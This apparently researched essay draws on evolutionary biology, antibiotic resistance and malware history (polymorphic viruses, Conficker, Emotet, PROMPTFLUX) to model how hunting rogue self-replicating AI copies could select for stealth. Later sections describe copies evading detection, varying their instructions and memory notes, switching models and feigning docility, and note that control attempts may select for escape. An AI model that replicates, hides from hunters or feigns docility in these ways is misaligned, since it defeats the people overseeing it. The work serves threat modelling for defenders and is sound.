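In much of Africa, people sleep under insecticide-treated nets, which kill mosquitoes that come to bite at night. As nets spread, researchers reported more biting outdoors and in the early evening. *The Importance of Mosquito Behavioural Adaptations to Malaria Control in Africa* calls this perhaps the best-documented behavioural change in malaria mosquitoes, and adds that behaviour is much harder to monitor than physical resistance to insecticide.

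It is less clear that the mosquitoes evolved. *Investigating associations between biting time in the malaria vector Anopheles arabiensis Patton* gives three possible explanations. Individual mosquitoes may adjust when they cannot reach people at the usual hour. Species that already preferred to feed outdoors may make up more of the survivors. Or genes that affect biting behaviour may have spread within a species, as glucose aversion did among cockroaches.

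*Heritability of biting time behaviours in the major African malaria vector* provides evidence that biting time is partly genetic. Researchers compared wild *Anopheles arabiensis* mosquitoes with their grandchildren, which they raised in semi-field conditions. The grandchildren of early biters were more likely to bite early, and those of late biters to bite late. The researchers estimated that inherited differences explain 11% of the variation in biting time.

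At that level, evolution would be slow. In the standard formula from animal breeding, the change per generation equals the heritability multiplied by the selected parents' average lead over the population. Suppose the females that survive the nets bite an hour earlier than average. Males don't bite, so the nets don't select them for early biting, and the parents' average lead is half an hour. The next generation would then bite only about three minutes earlier, so a full hour's shift would take around 18 generations. Mosquitoes breed fast enough to do that within a few years, but only if selection stayed just as strong.

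Other evidence suggests that some changes in mosquito behaviour are not inherited. *Biting time of day in malaria mosquitoes is modulated by nutritional status* concludes that poor nutrition alone may change when they bite. In a village in Burkina Faso with bed nets, mosquitoes bit at similar rates from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., without the usual night-time peak. *Behavioural plasticity of Anopheles coluzzii and Anopheles arabiensis* attributes this to flexible behaviour.

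Mosquitoes in western Kenya seem to have moved in the opposite direction. *Impact of Insecticide Resistance on P. falciparum Vectors' Biting* reports that peak biting among insecticide-resistant mosquitoes shifted from between 9 and 10 p.m. to between 3 and 4 a.m., when people are asleep. The suggested reason is that resistance removed the pressure to bite before people get under their nets.

Individuals with flexible behaviour can change it within their lifetimes, without the deaths and births that selection requires. If rogue copies all became quieter in the same week, when few had been removed, selection would be a poor explanation.

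Evasion can reduce the benefit of suppression without eliminating it. Whatever the cause, the nets remained worth using. *Daytime and public space exposure to Anopheles funestus bites* credits nets and indoor spraying with averting more than 500 million malaria cases between 2000 and 2015, although progress has since stalled.

### What resistance costs, and how the cost disappears

Glucose-averse cockroaches are at a disadvantage without bait, because the males are smaller and the females mature their eggs more slowly. Jensen, Wada-Katsumata and colleagues (2017), in *Persistence of a sugar-rejecting cockroach genotype under various dietary regimes*, tested whether this was enough to make the aversion become less common. They set up 48 cages without bait, each with ten averse and ten ordinary cockroaches. A cockroach accepts glucose only if it inherits the ordinary version of the gene from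 both parents, so 25% of later generations would accept it if both types did equally well.

After 12 months, more than 25% of the cockroaches on each of the four diets accepted glucose. On the diet where they could not avoid glucose, the share was already higher than expected at six months. On the other diets, it exceeded expectations only in the last three months, probably because crowding had made food scarce. But the glucose-averse and ordinary strains had lived apart in laboratories for decades, so other genetic differences between them may explain part of the result.

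The same reversal happens in the earlier model of rogue AI if the hunt stops. Clumsy copies in that model grow at 0.50 per week and evasive ones at 0.30, so a population that is 95% evasive would become 95% clumsy in about 29 weeks.

But a pause in the hunt would help only if something else limited the number of copies, as a fixed food ration limited the number of cockroaches. Without such a limit, the pause would be a disaster, because evasive copies would keep multiplying too. Starting from 1,000 copies, there would be about 6.5 million evasive copies after those 29 weeks, along with more than 120 million clumsy ones.

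Reversal also requires the disadvantage of resistance to last, and in bacteria it often doesn't. In the giant-plate experiments, many mutants that could grow at high doses grew poorly, and later mutations restored their growth without removing the resistance. Baym and colleagues counted more than 500 of these compensating mutants in a single ciprofloxacin run. If a similar change cut the disadvantage of evasion from 0.20 to 0.02 per week, the reversal that took 29 weeks would take almost six years, and with no disadvantage it would never happen.

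Cockroaches compensated less directly. A courting male offers the female a sugary secretion and mates while she feeds. Wada-Katsumata, Hatano and colleagues (2022) found in *Rapid evolution of an adaptive taste polymorphism disrupts courtship behavior* that the female's saliva breaks some of the sugar down into glucose, which often makes a glucose-averse female reject the male.

Wada-Katsumata, Hatano and Schal (2023), in *Gustatory polymorphism mediates a new adaptive courtship strategy*, then studied males from a strain that had been selected with glucose baits for about 150 generations. Their secretion contained more of a sugar that saliva breaks down less easily, and they began mating sooner, before averse females could leave. They mated about as successfully with averse females as with ordinary ones. Neither courtship trait was genetically linked to the aversion, so the traits were not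 simply side effects of the gene for rejecting glucose.

### Genes from other species

Bacteria can acquire DNA from sources other than a parent cell. In conjugation, one bacterium passes DNA to another through direct contact, often on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the main chromosome. In transformation, a cell takes up loose DNA from its surroundings. In transduction, a virus carries DNA from one bacterium to another. Transformation provided early evidence that genes consist of DNA. As Greenspan and Kukan recount, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty showed in 1944 that DNA was the substance that could transform pneumococci, a kind of bacteria.

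Bacteria can pass resistance genes to other species. An antibiotic for a lung infection, for example, also reaches harmless bacteria in the gut, and resistant ones that survive there may later pass their genes to a harmful species. A single plasmid can carry genes for resistance to several drugs, so treatment with one drug can favour bacteria that resist the others.

The earlier model leaves out this kind of transfer, since its clumsy lineages become evasive only through changes of their own. With transfer, a lineage can receive a trait that already works, and eliminating the lineage where it arose may come too late to stop the trait from spreading. For rogue AI, the equivalent could be as simple as one copy obtaining another's instructions. Dormancy would still be an advantage with gene transfer. Levin-Reisman and colleagues expect tolerance to help resistance become established whether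 the mutation arises in the cell or comes from another cell.

### How fast, and how much better

Large populations adapt quickly because they produce many variants, but a higher mutation rate does not always speed adaptation. In the trimethoprim experiments, bacteria with faulty DNA proofreading arose at least six times. They accumulated more than 60 mutations each, compared with fewer than 12 in the others, yet they reached the strongest band at roughly the same time. Most of the extra mutations appear to have been useless. How often rogue copies change their code or instructions would therefore be a poor guide to how quickly they are becoming harder to find.

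Some adaptations helped against more than one threat. *Deciphering Common Genetic Pathways to Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli* identifies 22 places in the genome involved in resistance to three antibiotics. They include genes that control how cells pump out toxic substances and respond to stress. These adaptations are still defences, and pumping out drugs more effectively does not make a bacterium better at finding food.

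The compensating mutants in the ciprofloxacin experiment came closest to all-round improvement. Many grew better than their parents and were also more resistant, and some were more resistant than the bacteria leading the advance. But they arose behind the front, where their relatives had already used up the food, and could not get past. When Baym and colleagues moved three of them ahead of the front, all three grew at a dose that stopped the leaders. Rogue copies spreading over a network would not have neighbours physically blocking them, so a copy that both hid better and multiplied faster could spread from wherever it arose.

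## How malware changed under antivirus pressure

Malware resembles rogue AI more closely than bacteria or cockroaches do. It runs on other people's computers against their wishes, much of it copies itself, and security companies have been removing it for decades without eliminating it. Over that time it has become much harder to detect. But people write malware and can find out which of their programs scanners catch, so their decisions, rather than selection, may account for most of the change.

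### Scanners and disguises

The first viruses that infected program files made exact copies of themselves. An antivirus researcher who received a sample looked for a signature, a sequence of bytes found in every copy of the virus and nowhere else, and scanners then searched files for it. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) recounts what happened next from inside the antivirus company Symantec. By November 1996, virus writers had produced more than 10,000 viruses for DOS, then the operating system on most personal computers.

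Virus writers responded to signatures by encrypting most of the virus, with a different key for each infection. But the short routine that decrypted the rest had to stay unencrypted and was identical in every copy, so scanners searched for that routine instead. Some routines had only 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, and signatures that short sometimes matched harmless programs. To avoid false alarms, scanners began trying to decrypt a suspicious file before reporting it.

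Polymorphic viruses then replaced the fixed decryption routine with an engine that wrote a new one for every infection. The more complex engines could write billions of billions of billions of them. But the virus still had to decrypt itself to run, so antivirus companies responded with emulation. The scanner runs a suspicious program inside a simulated computer, where it can do no damage, waits for the virus to decrypt itself, and then searches the simulated memory for an ordinary signature.

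Nachenberg reports that emulation let researchers add detection for a complex engine in minutes or hours, while the engine itself took weeks or months to write.

However, the emulator has to give up at some point, because few customers would accept a scanner that spent five minutes on every file. Some viruses filled their routines with instructions that did nothing, which could outlast it. *E. coli* exposed to ampicillin evolved much the same tactic, but the bacteria needed repeated rounds of killing to arrive at the right delay, while a programmer who knows that scanners have a time limit can simply add a delay.

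Evasion could also limit which computers a virus could run on. Nachenberg describes a possible virus whose decryption routine works only on an older type of processor. An emulator that imitates a newer processor might fail to decrypt it, but the virus would not run on newer computers either.

Later, antivirus companies added behavioural detection, which flags programs by what they do instead of what their code looks like. Malware authors turned to packers, programs that compress or encrypt finished malware and wrap it in a new outer layer. Criminals sell packing as a service, so an author no longer needs to know how to disguise malware. The Storm Worm attackers, who built a large network of hijacked computers, sent out thousands of differently wrapped programs and regularly changed the features of the wrapping that scanners might recognise. Other malware checks whether it is running on an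 analyst's machine and does nothing suspicious if it seems to be.

### Disguise is different from mutation

Polymorphic viruses look different in every generation, but Nachenberg writes that they "do not mutate at all" and rejects the comparison to mutating bacteria. People wrote the engines that vary the viruses' appearance, and these engines only imitate mutation. A virus that changed its own instructions at random would usually crash the infected program and alert the user.

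Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011), in *Darwin Inside the Machines*, similarly distinguish changes in a program's appearance from changes in its function. Attackers created more than 700,000 malicious programs in 2007, and as far as the researchers knew, humans had engineered every one. They knew of no malware designed to change its function from one generation to the next. All the disguised versions of a virus do the same things, so a behavioural signature that catches one catches the rest.

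Selection also works only if evasive copies pass on their advantage, and polymorphic viruses mostly do not. Each copy generates a new disguise and passes on only the engine that makes the disguises, which all its relatives also have. Removing the copies whose disguises happen to fail therefore does not make the next generation better at evading detection.

Ordinary machine code is also poorly suited to evolution. According to Iliopoulos and colleagues, it tolerates random changes to only a fraction of a percent of the code. Experiments with self-copying programs in simulations suggest that evolution works best when 10% to 40% of mutations don't affect a program's success. The instructions given to an AI agent may be closer to that range, since a word or two in a sentence can usually change without making it useless.

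Blind variation followed by selection has occurred in a few real cases. Random damage to one copy of the CIH virus altered a part that it did not need for copying itself, and the damaged version then escaped most scanners. An error in Microsoft Word corrupted macro viruses, which live in documents, and created thousands of variants. Many still worked because the original code made Word continue after errors. Scanners that recognised only the originals would have missed these variants and so helped them survive, as the model predicts. But Iliopoulos and colleagues present these cases as accidents, and they could point to only a handful.

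They also argued that malware could evolve if it borrowed whole working functions from other programs instead of altering single instructions. One laboratory strain of *E. coli* needed 31,500 generations to evolve a complex new ability, and a computer virus could go through that many within weeks. They predicted that behavioural detection would quickly stop working against such malware, though they conceded that most of what evolved might be harmless.

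### Conficker and the people blocking it

Conficker was a worm that spread through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw on 23 October 2008, and the worm appeared four weeks later. It infected millions of computers. Each copy generated a list of 250 domain names every day and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author could generate the same list, register one of the names in advance, and leave new code there.

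Researchers soon worked out how the worm generated its lists of domain names and began registering the names first. This effort grew into the Conficker Working Group, an informal alliance of software companies, academics and the organisations that run top-level domains such as .com. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned, dates the successive versions and describes how each differed from the last. Nobody has publicly identified the worm's author or authors.

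| Version | First seen | What defenders had done | What the author changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | Released a patch for the flaw | First version, with 250 names a day across five top-level domains |
| B | 29 December 2008 | Cut off access to an outside file that A used | Built the file into the worm, added USB drives as a way to spread, avoided known researchers' addresses |
| B++ | Mid-February 2009 | Begun blocking the names | Added a way to receive updates without a domain name |
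| C | Late February or early March 2009 | Blocked the names that A and B used | 50,000 names a day across about 110 top-level domains, and direct exchange of updates between infected computers |
| E | 7 April 2009 | Extended the blocking to C's names | Installed fake antivirus software, then removed itself on 3 May |

The author was following the defenders closely. Version B used an encryption method published only two and a half months earlier. Microsoft announced the alliance on 12 February 2009, and researchers identified B++ four days later. Four days is a short time to design and release a new version, so the author had probably noticed the blocking before the announcement, since anyone who tried to register one of the names would have found it taken.

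Piscitello (2010) recalls in *Conficker Summary and Review* that analysts at the research institute SRI called version C of the Conficker worm "a direct retort" to the blocking of domain names. Piscitello, who worked on the response for ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, concluded that blocking names "does not scale". A change to the worm's code raised the number of names from 250 a day to 50,000. The defenders had less than three weeks to organise blocking across more than 100 countries, and some national operators refused to block anything without a court order.

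The larger list also gave the group more chances to make mistakes. Each copy of version C tried 500 of the 50,000 names a day. If the group had missed 1% of the names, the author could have registered all 500 of the missed names, and each copy would have tried about five of them a day.

Selection explains almost none of this sequence. The main countermeasure was blocking domain names, which does not remove the worm from any computer, so both clumsy and evasive copies stayed in place. The worm became harder to control because its author saw the countermeasure and wrote a new version. Within weeks, almost a million existing installations changed from version A or B to C by downloading an update.

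More surprisingly, version C later shrank while the cruder versions A and B held steady. In early December 2009, researchers saw version C at 300,000 to 400,000 internet addresses, down from more than a million in April and falling by about 3% a week. Versions A and B were still at about six million addresses. Addresses are only a rough guide to the number of computers, but the difference is large.

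The Rendon Group does not list the Windows flaw among the ways version C spread. Version C seems to have arrived mainly as an update to computers that already had an earlier version, which would explain why it dwindled as people cleaned or replaced those computers. Versions A and B could keep infecting new computers. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009, and many people with counterfeit copies of Windows did not install updates at all.

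Malware gains nothing from evasion on a computer that nobody defends, so crude malware can stay common for years if there are many such computers, however hard security teams hunt elsewhere. The same might be true of rogue AI if enough suitable machines had inattentive owners. Most copies on those machines would then be crude, and security teams that studied only well-defended networks would overestimate how stealthy rogue copies are overall.

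Based on interviews with 15 members of the working group, The Rendon Group reported that members considered the effort a success because it kept the author from making full use of the worm. They saw the millions of computers that remained infected as their biggest failure. Some also suspected that the 50,000 names were partly a decoy to exhaust them, and that the real threat was the direct exchange of updates between computers.

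### Emotet's removal and return

Researchers discovered Emotet in 2014, when criminals were using it to attack bank customers. Its operators later used infected email attachments to break into computers and sold the access to other criminals. On 27 January 2021, Eurojust and Europol's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) announced that authorities from eight countries had taken over its network of several hundred servers from the inside. Police in Ukraine arrested two people who helped run it. Infected computers then reported to police-controlled servers, which the authorities used on 25 April to uninstall the malware everywhere at once.

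Defenders could not have sent Conficker an update of their own, because the worm accepted only updates carrying its author's cryptographic signature. Against Emotet, sending such an update effectively eliminated the network of infected computers.

The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that Emotet returned almost ten months after the takedown, when another criminal network, TrickBot, installed it on computers that TrickBot had already infected. The new network was small at first. According to the research firm AdvIntel, cited by the news site Security Affairs, a ransomware gang called Conti persuaded Emotet's former operator to restart it. Other groups had tried to offer the same service after the takedown, but AdvIntel thought none had matched Emotet, so there was still demand for it.

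Intel 471's *How the new Emotet differs from previous versions* (2021) compares the malware's old and new code. The new main program was based on code from December 2020 to January 2021, just before the takedown. The operators had replaced the encryption and changed how infected computers communicated with the servers. They had also moved the check of a computer's running programs into a separate component. The old version sent a list of these programs when it first contacted the servers. The new version sent the list afterward, and the servers delivered no other components until they received it. This would let the operators withhold those components from machines that looked like an analyst's.

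The mass uninstall cannot have selected for any of this. It removed every copy that ran the servers' commands, however stealthy, and the network did not regrow from a group of unusually stealthy survivors. The operators still had the source code, and they knew from public announcements how the police had beaten them. Replacing the encryption was an obvious precaution after the police had been inside the old network, although Intel 471's comparison shows only what changed and doesn't establish the motive.

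According to the security company ESET (2023), after Emotet returned, its operators improved all of its existing components several times, added new ones, and worked hard to prevent researchers from tracking the network. Activity dropped in July 2022 and resumed in November. ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus* reports that the security firm Proofpoint was then blocking hundreds of thousands of Emotet emails every day. By July 2023 Emotet had gone quiet again.

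Emotet's history shows why eradication has to include the source as well as the running copies. Its operators restarted from a recent version with most of its features intact. A rogue AI restarted from a clean download of an open-weight model would lack whatever earlier copies had learned, but a criminal who kept backups of its notes and instructions could restore them, and could first revise them based on what had led to the shutdown.

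### Forty years of source code

If antivirus pressure made malware more capable, some sign of it should appear in the code. Most malware circulates only in compiled form, which is hard to analyse, but Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero (2018), in *The MalSource Dataset*, collected source code for 456 samples from 1975 to 2016. They checked that each sample worked, then measured it with standard software-engineering tools.

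Malware programs grew much longer. Until the mid-1990s, viruses rarely exceeded 1,000 lines of code. Most samples from 1997 to 2005 had several thousand, and many from 2007 onwards had tens of thousands. Zeus, which stole bank details, had 61,752 lines in 2007, and SpyNet, a remote-control program, had 179,682 in 2014.

Calleja and colleagues say malware size grew nearly tenfold per decade. However, their fitted trends are 11% a year for lines of code and 14% for the number of files, which compound to only about threefold and fourfold per decade. The tenfold figure describes the largest programs better than typical ones. Some successful malware stayed small, including Dexter, which attacked shop payment terminals in 2012 and had 2,701 lines of code.

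A typical sample took an estimated one person-month to write in the 1990s and 10 to 20 by the mid-2000s, and a few later ones took hundreds. These estimates come from a formula that converts lines of code into labour, so they follow from the growth in code size and are not separate evidence. The code's structure changed less than its size, and individual functions were about as complex as those in ordinary software.

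None of these measurements isolates the effect of antivirus software. Calleja and colleagues attribute the growth to better programming tools and to operating systems that offered more features to exploit, both of which made ordinary software larger too. The kinds of malware in the collection also changed, from small viruses to packages that include a control server and a web interface for the criminal. Much of that extra code does not need to evade detection on a victim's computer. *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (Smith, 2014) lists changes in the computing environment and competition between malware programs as causes, alongside antivirus software.

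Code that malware authors copy from one another gives a more direct view of evasion, which was a fairly small part of what they shared. Calleja and colleagues sorted 200 copied passages by purpose, and only 17 were for resisting analysis or disabling antivirus software. The rest did things like infecting machines, spreading, or handling files and network connections. The passages for resisting analysis were much longer on average, but mostly because of a single packer of 22,709 lines.

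A newer collection casts doubt on the idea that malware must keep growing. *MASCOT* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gathered 6,032 Windows samples from 2000 to early 2025, mostly from the second half of that period. These programs averaged 5,721 lines, compared with 6,567 in the older collection. The two collections are not strictly comparable, because all the newer samples came from the code-sharing site GitHub, where serious criminals are unlikely to publish their best work. *MASCOT* suggests that modern malware can be shorter because it uses ready-made packages and moves complicated work to cloud servers.

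### What malware inherits

Li and colleagues also built family trees of malware by comparing programs function by function to find copied code, then using dates to work out the direction of copying. One line of descent connects 13 programs from 1997 to 2025. Code from viruses and worms of around 2000 reappears in many later kinds of malware, including programs that record keystrokes. An earlier study, which they summarise, sorted 93,000 malware samples from internet-connected devices into families and traced code that had passed from one family to another.

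Code passes between malware programs much as genes pass between bacterial species. A useful function can appear in an unrelated program years after its first author has stopped working, and removing the original program doesn't prevent this. The comparison is limited, because a person reads the code, decides it would be useful, and fits it into the new program.

Malware authors also copy mistakes. Li and colleagues found one programming flaw in 65% of the 20 programs that had borrowed most from Mydoom, an email worm, compared with 7% of all the C and C++ programs in the collection. Defenders can use inherited flaws to recognise, or even attack, relatives of known malware. Copies of a rogue AI that shared a base model would probably share its weaknesses, including any unrelated to hiding.

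Old code sometimes escapes detection without changing. Li and colleagues submitted 1,161 programs to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with more than 70 antivirus engines, and 9.9% of them escaped every engine. Some of the undetected programs contained functions from a worm written in 2009, still under their original names. Many of these programs may never have infected anyone, so antivirus companies may have had little reason to look for them. If old code can survive just because nobody is looking for it, survival under antivirus pressure is weak evidence of adaptation.

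The philosopher Boudry, who doubts that AI will turn dangerous on its own, calls computer viruses a "decades-long natural experiment" in self-spreading software. He notes that they have not taken over the internet, and he expects any runaway AI to face the same permanent arms race with no decisive winner. The history of malware so far supports him on the outcome. However, he also describes viruses as constantly mutating, and most of that mutation was disguise. Viruses depended on human authors, who needed weeks to write a new engine and months to rebuild a network, so their history is much weaker evidence about software that could work out for itself why its copies were disappearing.

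### Malware that asks a language model for help

On 5 November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that attackers had begun using malware that calls on AI models while it runs. One example, PROMPTFLUX, queries Google's Gemini model for new ways to disguise its own code. Digital Watch's *Google flags adaptive malware that rewrites itself with AI* describes PROMPTFLUX as experimental and says it was meant to get past scanners that rely on fixed signatures. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025) overstates the evidence about this program.

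Polymorphic viruses had solved that problem by the 1990s. A language model might write more varied disguises than the old engines could, and malware authors would no longer have to spend months building an engine. But a program that changes only its appearance is still exposed when it runs, so emulation and behavioural detection should work against it as they did before. Relying on Gemini also adds a new weakness, because Google can refuse the requests or cut off the account.

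Google Threat Intelligence Group's follow-up, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), came three months later, on 12 February. It covers the last quarter of 2025 and mostly describes attackers using AI to research targets, deceive people and write malware faster. It presents its findings as early indicators and proofs of concept. For hunters, faster malware development may matter more in the near term than programs that rewrite themselves. If an author with AI help could produce the next Conficker in days, defenders would have far less time than the three weeks they had in 2009.

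PROMPTFLUX also gets no feedback on which disguises failed, so its changes are blind even if a capable model writes each one. Such feedback made Conficker's author effective. The author saw that defenders had blocked the domain names and changed the part of the worm that depended on them. The Toronto worm came closer to this when it rewrote its own code to get around security controls it had run into, although no one was hunting it on its test network.

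## What could vary and be inherited in a rogue AI

Removing some copies changes what later copies are like only if the copies differ in ways that their descendants inherit. Malware mostly lacked such differences, so people had to write its improvements. A rogue AI has more parts that could vary and be inherited. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list prompts, memories, tools, code and small additions to a model's weights, and suggest asking whether any given AI agent can "become a lineage".

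| Part | What a new copy receives | How it could change | What removal could favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's weights | An exact copy | Compression, or a switch to another model | Models that hunters are not looking for |
| Fine-tuned changes | An exact copy | Another training run | Quieter habits trained into the model |
| Scaffold code | An exact copy, unless a model rewrites it | Edits by the agent | Slower scanning, smaller file transfers |
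| Instructions | An exact or reworded copy | Rewording, additions, omissions | Caution, working in short bursts |
| Memory files | The notes as they stand that day | New entries, summaries, deletions | Notes that lead copies away from watched machines |

### Weights and fine-tuning

Computers copy files almost perfectly. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare this with DNA copying in animal and plant cells, which generally leaves at most one lasting error per ten billion letters. At that rate, a copy of a 27-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 432 billion bits, would contain about 43 wrong bits. File transfers can do better, because the receiving machine can check the file against a short number computed from the original and fetch it again if they don't match.

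Hintze (2026) concludes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model that reproduces by copying its weight file cannot evolve, because every copy is the same. Hintze also tested deliberately imperfect copying, using tiny language models with 10,761 weights each. Every model wrote out a short program that copied the model's weights, changed a few at random and saved the result as the model's offspring. The program also contained code for playing a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones, and models whose code played better left more offspring.

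Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, about one weight changed per copy, and most populations died out because the changes broke the copying program faster than selection could remove the broken models. At every rate, the average score of the working models rose from 50% to only 57–60%. Larger models might tolerate random changes to their weights better, but these results are poor evidence that such changes would make a rogue AI stealthier.

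Deliberate changes are more plausible. A copy that moves to a smaller machine can compress its weights by rounding them, and its descendants inherit the rounded numbers. A copy can also install a different model, as Claude did when it installed Qwen for Palisade. If hunters searched disks for the files of one well-known model, lineages that ran a different model would be more likely to survive.

Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a model's behaviour. It often produces an adapter, a small separate file of changes to the weights, which descendants can copy exactly. Making a new adapter takes training examples and time on suitable hardware, so new adapters would appear more slowly than new lines of instructions. Hintze suggested that a lineage could copy its weights and fine-tune each copy on an inherited collection of texts, but did not test this.

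Training a new model from scratch on the parent's output is much harder. Hintze tried it with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest general-purpose language models. After about two days of training on a data-centre GPU, the child could reproduce the instructions for making further children, but on standard tests it kept only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. Hintze estimates that 100 better-trained children would take four and a half years to train on one consumer graphics card, or about 16 days each. At that rate, a copy that lasted a few weeks could leave only one or two children, each less capable than its parent.

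### Code, instructions and notes

A scaffold is a set of ordinary files, so a copy can pass it on unchanged. But some agents rewrite their own scaffolds, and how accurately the scaffold is inherited then depends on which model does the rewriting. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives Self-Evolution*, measured this with an agent that searched for objects in a simulated household. The agent's code included a table of likely hiding places. The order of nearly tied entries made no measurable difference to the agent's success, so the researchers could use it as a marker of descent. They then had language models rewrite the code to improve the agent's performance, without telling the models about the marker.

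Llama-3.3-70B preserved 99.9% of the order in each rewrite, and gpt-oss-120b preserved 0.2%. In nearly every rewrite, gpt-oss copied a few rows and added a comment that the rest was unchanged, and the software saved the shortened file as the new version. Two lineages that started with the same scaffold could therefore inherit very different amounts of it because their base models differed.

Code also breaks easily. In another of Hintze's experiments, small models learned to write the code for building and training their offspring. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring received an exact copy. The other 17 received code with random errors, and none of those 17 worked. One saved its model under a garbled file name, so the next step could not find it.

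Plain-language instructions tolerate changes far better than a computer virus's code does. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) generated 1,751 sets of instructions by having a model reword earlier ones, and every agent still submitted an answer in every round. The comparison with code isn't like for like, because a competent model's rewording does less damage than random errors do, but a rogue AI's instructions would probably change through rewording too. If most rewordings leave a working agent, a lineage can try many more variations than a computer virus could.

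Memory files change fastest, because an agent adds to them as it works. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a recent system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run. Two copies that start identical could differ within hours, and each would pass its own notes to its descendants. In the household-device tests, notes from earlier copies have already helped later ones install software.

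Inherited notes can also decay. Hintze gave one lineage of small models 100 facts to carry, with no reward for keeping them. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors, and the latest model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. A rogue AI that copied its notes as files would avoid this kind of decay, but one that summarised them for each new copy might not. A warning about a decoy could disappear from the summary if no copy had met it recently.

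### Agents without their own weights

A copy doesn't need its own weights if it can pay for or steal access to a model on a company's servers. It then consists of instructions, notes and a scaffold, which might take up a megabyte, while a 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 54,000 megabytes. Copying takes seconds instead of the 30 to 60 minutes that Palisade measured. The new copy also doesn't need a GPU, so suitable machines are much easier to find. Such a lineage passes on only text and code, which are the parts that change most readily.

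A rogue AI that relies on a model run by a company is vulnerable to that company, which receives every request and can close the account, as Google could with PROMPTFLUX. Closing accounts could favour copies whose requests resemble those of ordinary customers, or lineages that spread their accounts over several companies and keep an open-weight model in reserve. The company can also update its model, which would change the behaviour of every copy that uses it at once, without any selection.

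Lineages that carry a capable model would be harder to shut down, so they would probably do better under a determined hunt once models can copy themselves reliably. Lineages without weights could still survive on machines too weak to run a model. Many would die out, though, because being able to copy and vary doesn't ensure that the average copy replaces itself before someone closes its account.

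### When every copy is the same

If all copies are identical, hunting cannot select among them. It can shrink the population, but the remaining copies are no stealthier than the ones removed.

Identical copies still behave differently from day to day, because language models generate text partly at random and the machines they run on differ. One copy may survive a search because it happened to do little that week. Unless it writes something down that makes later copies less active, its descendants will be as easy to detect as the rest.

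Identical copies also share weaknesses. If the base model is open-weight, hunters can download it and look for those weaknesses in a laboratory. A decoy that reliably fools the model, or a message that makes it stop work, should succeed against most of the population. The same method would fail against any lineage that had switched to another model, so even a little variety could save some copies.

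A rogue AI might prefer to avoid that variety. If it wants its goals to outlast it, it has a reason to make exact copies, since an altered descendant might pursue other goals. Hintze makes this argument in a note to AI readers, warning that after enough generations their lineage would "no longer be you".

Selection can have the same effect without foresight. In Hintze's experiment with random changes to the weights, 12 populations stopped mutating. Their models had come to write a stray "#" in the line of the program that changed the weights, which made the computer ignore the rest of that line. These models took over because none of their offspring were broken. When Hintze prevented exact copies from reproducing, all 80 populations in the follow-up test died out. In a population of models that wrote out their own code, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations.

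If a rogue population froze like this, a detection method that worked once would keep working. But an agent could protect its goals and let its methods vary. Hintze built a lineage along these lines, training each model to reproduce most of its code faithfully while varying the 64 letters that controlled the block-catching player. The player was perfect after 107 steps, and on average 16 of every 20 offspring were identical outside those letters.

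The protection wasn't complete. At step 97, an error damaged the code that produced the variation, and it could no longer generate three of the 12 possible letters. Written instructions also protect imperfectly. In one version of the household test, Qwen3.6 lost or changed the table in 52.5% of rewrites, and Li and colleagues cut this to 11.4% by adding a comment with an instruction to keep the table. If that rate held, about 30% of lineages would still have the table intact after ten rewrites. An agent that guarded its goals with a similar instruction would preserve them more reliably by copying the file than by letting a model rewrite it.

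### The dispute over domesticated and feral AI

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems are already close to evolving in dangerous ways. Much of the dispute goes back to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) by Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argues that competition exposes AI to natural selection even if no AI escapes, because companies and armies copy the agents that perform best and drop the others. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will tend to win. Since AI generations could pass in minutes, Hendrycks expects the most influential agents to end up pursuing their own interests with little regard for humans.

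Boudry and Friederich replied that selection produces selfishness only under some conditions, the most important being who controls reproduction. Breeders have made many kinds of dogs meek and obedient by choosing which ones have puppies. AI systems are domesticated in the same sense, because people decide which to copy and which to discard. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and could breed AI weapons. But competition doesn't have to favour dangerous traits. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become safer because passengers and regulators punish them for crashes.

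One objection is that an intelligent AI could work out what its breeders want and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would do this only if it were already selfish, so the objection assumes what it sets out to explain. Their answer is fair as a point about where selfishness comes from, but it doesn't help a breeder whose AI is already selfish, for whatever reason.

In April 2026, PNAS published *Evolvable AI*, by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry. The abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. Müller and his colleagues write that in ecosystem scenarios, even very simple replicators reliably evolve to cheat, deceive and live off others.

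*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, also gives a reason to doubt that the domestication of AI will last. Farmers bred animals for traits that left human control intact, it says, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which could weaken that control. The summary also warns that any attempt to control AI reproduction will select most strongly for escape unless the control is perfect.

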